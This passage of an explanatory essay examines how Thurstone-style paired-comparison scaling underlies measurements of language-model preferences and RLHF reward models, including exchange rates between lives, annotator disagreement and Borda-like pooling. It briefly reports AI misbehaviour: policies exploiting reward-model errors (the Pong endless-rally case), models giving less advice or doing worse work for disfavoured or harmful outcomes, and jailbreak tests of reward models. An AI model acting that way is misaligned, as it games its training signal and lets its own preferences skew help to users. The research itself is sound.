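A ranking of prizes is not enough to predict how someone values a gamble between them, because that depends on how far apart the prizes are in utility. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by adding gambles to the comparisons. They estimated each gamble's scale value from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values.

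As models got larger, the value they placed on an uncertain event came closer, on average, to the average value they placed on its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The same pattern held when models had to infer the probabilities themselves. For example, the value a model placed on a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was close to the average value it placed on victories by individual Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely each was to win.

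This is better evidence than a high accuracy score that the distances are meaningful, because stretching part of the scale would generally spoil the match. But a shrinking average gap does not show that the rule holds for every kind of outcome. Almost any sensible chooser would place a lottery between its best and worst prizes, which limits the error if the prizes are close together.

### What do exchange rates between lives rest on?

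The paper's most alarming figures are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They first estimated scale values for outcomes that each combined a country with a number of lives. For each country, they then fitted a logarithmic curve to these values:

U(N) = a ln N + b

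Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. An exchange rate is the number of American lives at which the American curve reaches the same height as the Japanese curve does for one life:

N = exp( (b_Japan − b_US) / a_US )

In principle, an exchange rate can be found from an ordering alone. If a model chooses 10 American lives as often as one Japanese life, any scale that fits its choices gives the two outcomes equal value. An experimenter could find such a tie by varying the numbers. Fitting a curve smooths out noise and estimates values for numbers that the experimenter didn't test. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fit very closely, and they left out cases where it fit badly.

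But a single exchange rate also requires the curves to have the same slope. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are being compared. Suppose the Japanese slope is 80 percent of the American one, and one Japanese life is worth 10 American lives. Then 100 Japanese lives are worth about 400 American lives, a rate of about four to one.

The formula also turns small gaps on the scale into large ratios. If a change in wording halved the gap between the two countries without affecting the slope, an exchange rate of 10 would fall to about 3, though the order of the countries would stay the same.

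In his lecture, Thurstone described a parallel case with people. Eggan, who later became an anthropologist, asked groups of people to choose between nationalities. One group chose whom they would rather associate with, another whom they would rather have as a fellow student, and another whom they would rather have their sister marry. The percentages differed widely between groups, but the rank order of the nationalities was essentially the same. Thurstone thought the wording had changed the dispersions.

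Mazeika and colleagues tested their results for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with different option labels and several phrasings of the question, and the scale values remained highly correlated. This is good evidence for a stable overall scale, but weaker evidence for a particular exchange rate. Because the outcomes include both a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact, the correlation can be high even if the gap between two neighboring outcomes doubles.

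The question is also ambiguous. The prompt presents the options as observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. It does not ask the model to decide who should be saved, and it does not specify what happens to the people in the other option. A model could therefore treat the question as a choice between two pieces of news, and the rarer or more surprising rescue might seem like better news. An exchange rate calculated from such answers therefore does not establish the rate at which the model would sacrifice some lives to save others.

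The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose option A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored option B. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that chose A both times counted as indifferent. They argue that models express indifference by sticking to one position, because averaging made the scale much better at predicting new choices. But averaging would also help if the models had a bias toward one position that sometimes hid a real preference.

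In that case, averaging would preserve the ranking of two outcomes but shrink the distance between them. Suppose a model without position bias would choose X over Y 69 percent of the time, a deviate of 0.5. A strong bias toward option A shifts the deviate by 2 in favor of whichever outcome comes first. The model then chooses X 99 percent of the time when X comes first and 7 percent when it comes second. The average is 53 percent, which implies less than a sixth of the true distance.

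Treating the curve as a utility for gambles adds another assumption. A logarithmic curve would then make saving 10 people for certain exactly as good as an even chance of saving one or 100. A model might choose that way, but a good fit to its choices between certain outcomes cannot show that it does.

### Do measured preferences motivate behavior?

Thurstone warned against using behavior to validate an attitude scale. Samuel Stouffer had found fair agreement between people's answers about Prohibition and their behavior. Thurstone replied that a man's words and actions could be consistent and still misrepresent how he felt, and that his friends would have to ask him in private to learn his real attitude. A mismatch with behavior does not refute a scale meant to measure feelings either, but behavior is the main concern for the safety of AI systems.

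Mazeika and colleagues tested behavior with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models' answers matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the preferences do not depend on a choice between A and B, but the answers are still only statements about what the model would do.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether models' preferences affect the help users receive. They asked five leading models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and are closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to.

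The models' advice closely matched their preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they preferred less. These are real effects on users, although asking which recipient a user should support is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

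The results were much weaker when preferences could only affect the quality of the work. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on more complex tasks that required the models to act as agents.

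Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models put more effort into work that would bring about outcomes they prefer. They fitted Thurstone scales for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scales predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. Each comparison was between a prompt offering an outcome from the top third of that model's scale and one offering an outcome from the bottom third.

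Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered. Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger gap in utility did not improve the work, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

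The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for maximum effort, the resulting work won 76.8 percent of comparisons against work written without it. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 percent. Preferred outcomes also failed to improve on the ordinary prompt, even though the appeal for effort had easily beaten it.

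One objection is that the models may have recognized the competition as fake. In a discussion below the accompanying post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers replied that harmful outcomes did change the work in the same setup. When the sponsor promised to fund something like ethnically targeted bioweapons, the work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work written with no outcome on offer, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models' written reasoning also rarely showed suspicion. As a partial exception to the null result, the post mentions that models seemed to do worse work for low-ranked policies when the gap in utility was largest.

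The results for harmful outcomes show that the models did not ignore what the sponsor was funding. A model may still prefer one cause even if it does not write better essays to benefit it, just as a conscientious translator may care which charity receives a prize and still translate equally well for either. The prompt reproduced in the post also included an instruction to focus solely on the essay topic, which could have discouraged the model from letting the outcome affect its writing. Zhou and Ackerman's results are therefore strong evidence that these preferences do not motivate models to write better, but weaker evidence about how models choose directly between outcomes.

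A language model's answers to preference questions can be an unreliable guide to its choices, even choices that require no planning ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the final round of several games with predictions based only on preference questions. No moves follow the final round, so poor planning cannot explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from how the models played, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves.

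## How do reward models for language models use the same idea, and what do they inherit?

Developers fit scales to human choices to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give responses scores that predict the annotators' choices. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

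### Citation and shared mathematics

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that are hard to write down, such as doing a backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, or marked that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

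In Christiano and colleagues' model, the log odds of preferring one clip to another equal the difference in their total predicted rewards. The paper cites Bradley and Terry for this formula, along with Luce, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Elo ratings, but not Thurstone. By citation, the method descends from the Bradley–Terry model and Luce's choice axiom, and its only link to Case V is mathematical.

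They made one change to the formula: they assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The predicted preference can then never exceed 95 percent. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 10 gives a contrary answer a probability of one in 22,000, so a single mistake could distort the fitted rewards. Under the changed formula, that probability is about one in 20.

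Earlier work in machine learning had used Thurstone's normal curve. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set the probability of preferring option v to option u at Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)), where f is an option's value and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is Case V, including its factor of 1.414, but they presented the formula as new and did not cite Thurstone. Their addition to Case V was the Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar values to options with similar features and can therefore predict preferences for options that nobody has compared.

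Some later papers cite Thurstone. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) traces random utility models back to his work in the 1920s. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites his article on crimes as the source of a reward model that gives each response its own dispersion.

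### From a table of scale values to a network

Thurstone could calculate a separate scale value for each of 19 crimes. This is impossible for responses to prompts, because there are too many of them and most appear in only one comparison. Reward models therefore use a neural network to compute the values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and a response y, this number is the reward r(x, y).

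For each comparison, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic curve rather than a dispersion. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

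Developers then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to earn a high average reward. They subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Without this penalty, the policy could exploit errors in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

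Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training changes the odds of producing one response instead of another, relative to the original model π_ref, by a factor of exp(reward difference / β). If β is 1, a difference of 1.10 triples the odds. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 59,000. Training thus depends on how far apart the responses are on the reward scale as well as their order.

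Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the reward, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers put this expression into the same loss and train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### What a reward difference means

As on Thurstone's scale, the zero of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show that the first response is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that such scores therefore provide no reliable threshold for separating good responses from bad ones.

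The size of the difference between two responses' rewards depends on how much annotators disagree. If 75 percent prefer one response, the loss for that pair is lowest at the usual Bradley–Terry distance of 1.10. At 99 percent, the best difference is 4.60. If everyone agrees, a pair fitted separately has no finite best difference, because widening it always lowers the loss. In practice, the network fits many pairs at once, so disagreement about similar pairs keeps the difference smaller, as do limits on training. A variant of DPO called identity preference optimization (IPO) instead aims for a fixed difference, to avoid overfitting when the labels are unanimous.

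A large reward difference therefore means that people reliably prefer one response, but not necessarily that it is much more useful. Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in an obvious typing error, and 99 percent of annotators prefer the clean one. Two other answers differ in advice that could prevent serious harm, but only 75 percent of annotators notice. The typing error then produces a reward difference about four times as large as the advice does.

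Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared reward differences with a separate measure of preference strength, the difference between the scores that language models had given to responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. After ordinary DPO training of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.30. The scores are themselves noisy, but the result shows that a reward difference may be only a weak indicator of rated strength.

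### What happens when annotators disagree

Reward models also inherit the practice of pooling different people's judgments, which Thurstone considered safe for handwriting only if particular prejudices did not split the group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students.

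Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grants, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80 percent of comparisons favor leaving them out. If low-income users gained only 2 units, mentioning the grants would lower average utility by 0.4 units, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

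They also proved that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores instead order the items by their average win rate against the other items. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. These are the win rates:

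| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. It predicts that 42 percent prefer A to B, although 60 percent do. This happens because, at the best fit, each item's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so the item that wins most often overall, here B, must have the highest score.

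Including response C puts B ahead of A, even though nobody ranks C above B. Without C, A would come first. This happens even though the model satisfies Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are available. The order also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A would come first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats pooling as a social choice rather than a neutral measurement, and notes that DPO has the same problem.

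Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60 percent for A, 50 percent for C and 40 percent for B, and their favorite, A, would win.

Putting B first may be reasonable, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 percent rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as a rule that favors such consensus candidates. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), however, calls the result counterintuitive in an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colors. A developer might well want to favor consensus candidates, but should know that the loss function produces this result.

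The proof assumes that the reward model can give every response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that rules restricted to linear reward functions cannot reproduce the Borda count, so a real network may only approximate it.

Pooling annotators' choices distorts the distances between rewards even if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes. Suppose half the annotators value one response 3 units more than another, and half value it 1 unit less. The first group chooses it 95 percent of the time and the second 27 percent, for an overall rate of 61 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.45, less than half the average difference of 1.

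### Restoring what Case V leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a dispersion σ, and the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_preferred − μ_rejected) / √(σ²_preferred + σ²_rejected) )

This is Thurstone's Case III, which can closely but not exactly match the percentages in the example with A, B and C. With means of 29, 4 and 0 and dispersions of 100, 1 and 1, it predicts that 60 percent prefer A to B, 61 percent prefer A to C, and nearly everyone prefers B to C. A now has the highest mean, but a cautious developer who scored each response by a low point in its distribution would still choose B.

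The researchers tested this kind of caution on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The standard model did so 25.1 percent of the time. The rate was higher for the two models that learned a distribution of scores for each response, at 30.5 percent for the one that used means and dispersions and 32.1 percent for the one that used score categories. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution cut these rates to 20.3 and 13.4 percent respectively, with accuracy on helpfulness about 2 points below the standard model's. The benefit therefore came from the cautious scoring rule, which requires a distribution, and not from learning the distribution alone.

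Fang and colleagues found that dispersions alone added little. On the RewardBench benchmark, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset reached 79.4 percent accuracy, and a model with learned dispersions reached 78.7. Comparisons don't determine the zero or unit of such a model's scale, and its means and dispersions were strongly correlated. The researchers therefore added two labels per response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the first and a 50 percent chance of exceeding the second, its mean and dispersion must both be 1. The idea resembles the sorting method that Adams and Messick analyzed.

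With these labels, accuracy rose to between 79.9 and 83.8 percent. But the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than better-determined dispersions. The labels also didn't help in every test. After training on another dataset, MultiPref, a version with threshold labels scored 58.2 percent on a second benchmark, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3.

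The distribution of a response's reward doesn't have to be normal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that learns a probability for each rating on an ordered scale, so it can represent divided opinion as a distribution with two peaks. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models.

Another approach is to collect data on how strong preferences are. Developers can subtract a margin from the reward difference in the loss, so that strongly preferred responses need a larger lead in reward. Meta's Llama 2 used margins based on annotators' ratings. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger, and use the reward difference of the weaker one as the margin for the stronger. Their method compares distances directly, whereas Thurstone inferred them from inconsistencies in people's answers.

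When GPT-4.1-mini supplied these judgments, the resulting model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for margins based on scores. Another reward model judged these comparisons, and in a separate check it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 percent of prompts. Predicting more preferences correctly does not guarantee a better reward for training. In an experiment with judgments derived from the dataset's scores, one way of choosing pairs raised accuracy from 71 to 80 percent but produced worse responses than a method that left accuracy at 71.

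Other researchers model the annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary between people. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which everyone is equally reliable. People may also fall into types with different preferences, but Raheja and Pochhi report that paired comparisons alone cannot identify these types. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, although the compromise is B in the first case and A in the second.

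In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let the language model offer several responses instead of choosing a single winner. They prove that with k responses, a suitable model can achieve a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any model that offers one response, and that no method can guarantee more in general. In the 60/40 example, offering both A and B gives every annotator their favorite.

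### When the simple model is enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the responses. A developer can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which would be the same one if the scale were stretched. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model orders responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each, under a mild condition on its shape. The noise can be normal, so the order can be right even when the model's curve is wrong. As in Case V, the important assumption is that dispersions are equal. In their simulation, options with a high average but very variable utility got scores that were too low, the same effect that may have put rape above homicide on Thurstone's scale of crimes.

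The curve also matters little when responses are close in quality. Zhang and Ying write that the normal and logistic models are then often the most accurate and the easiest to use. Near an even split, the two differ almost only in their unit, so the choice between them can be made on convenience. The logistic distance is 1.60 times the normal one at 60 percent and 1.62 times at 70 percent, but 1.98 times at 99 percent. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses the normal curve to find the language model that suits a user, because it combines easily with Gaussian processes and gives good estimates of uncertainty after a few questions.

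A more flexible model can do worse. When Fang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several responses, the Bradley–Terry model and the one with learned dispersions performed about equally well. During reinforcement learning, however, the model with learned dispersions but no threshold labels quickly degraded as the policy exploited its errors. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, which treat a 60 percent preference as unanimous, also degraded quickly.
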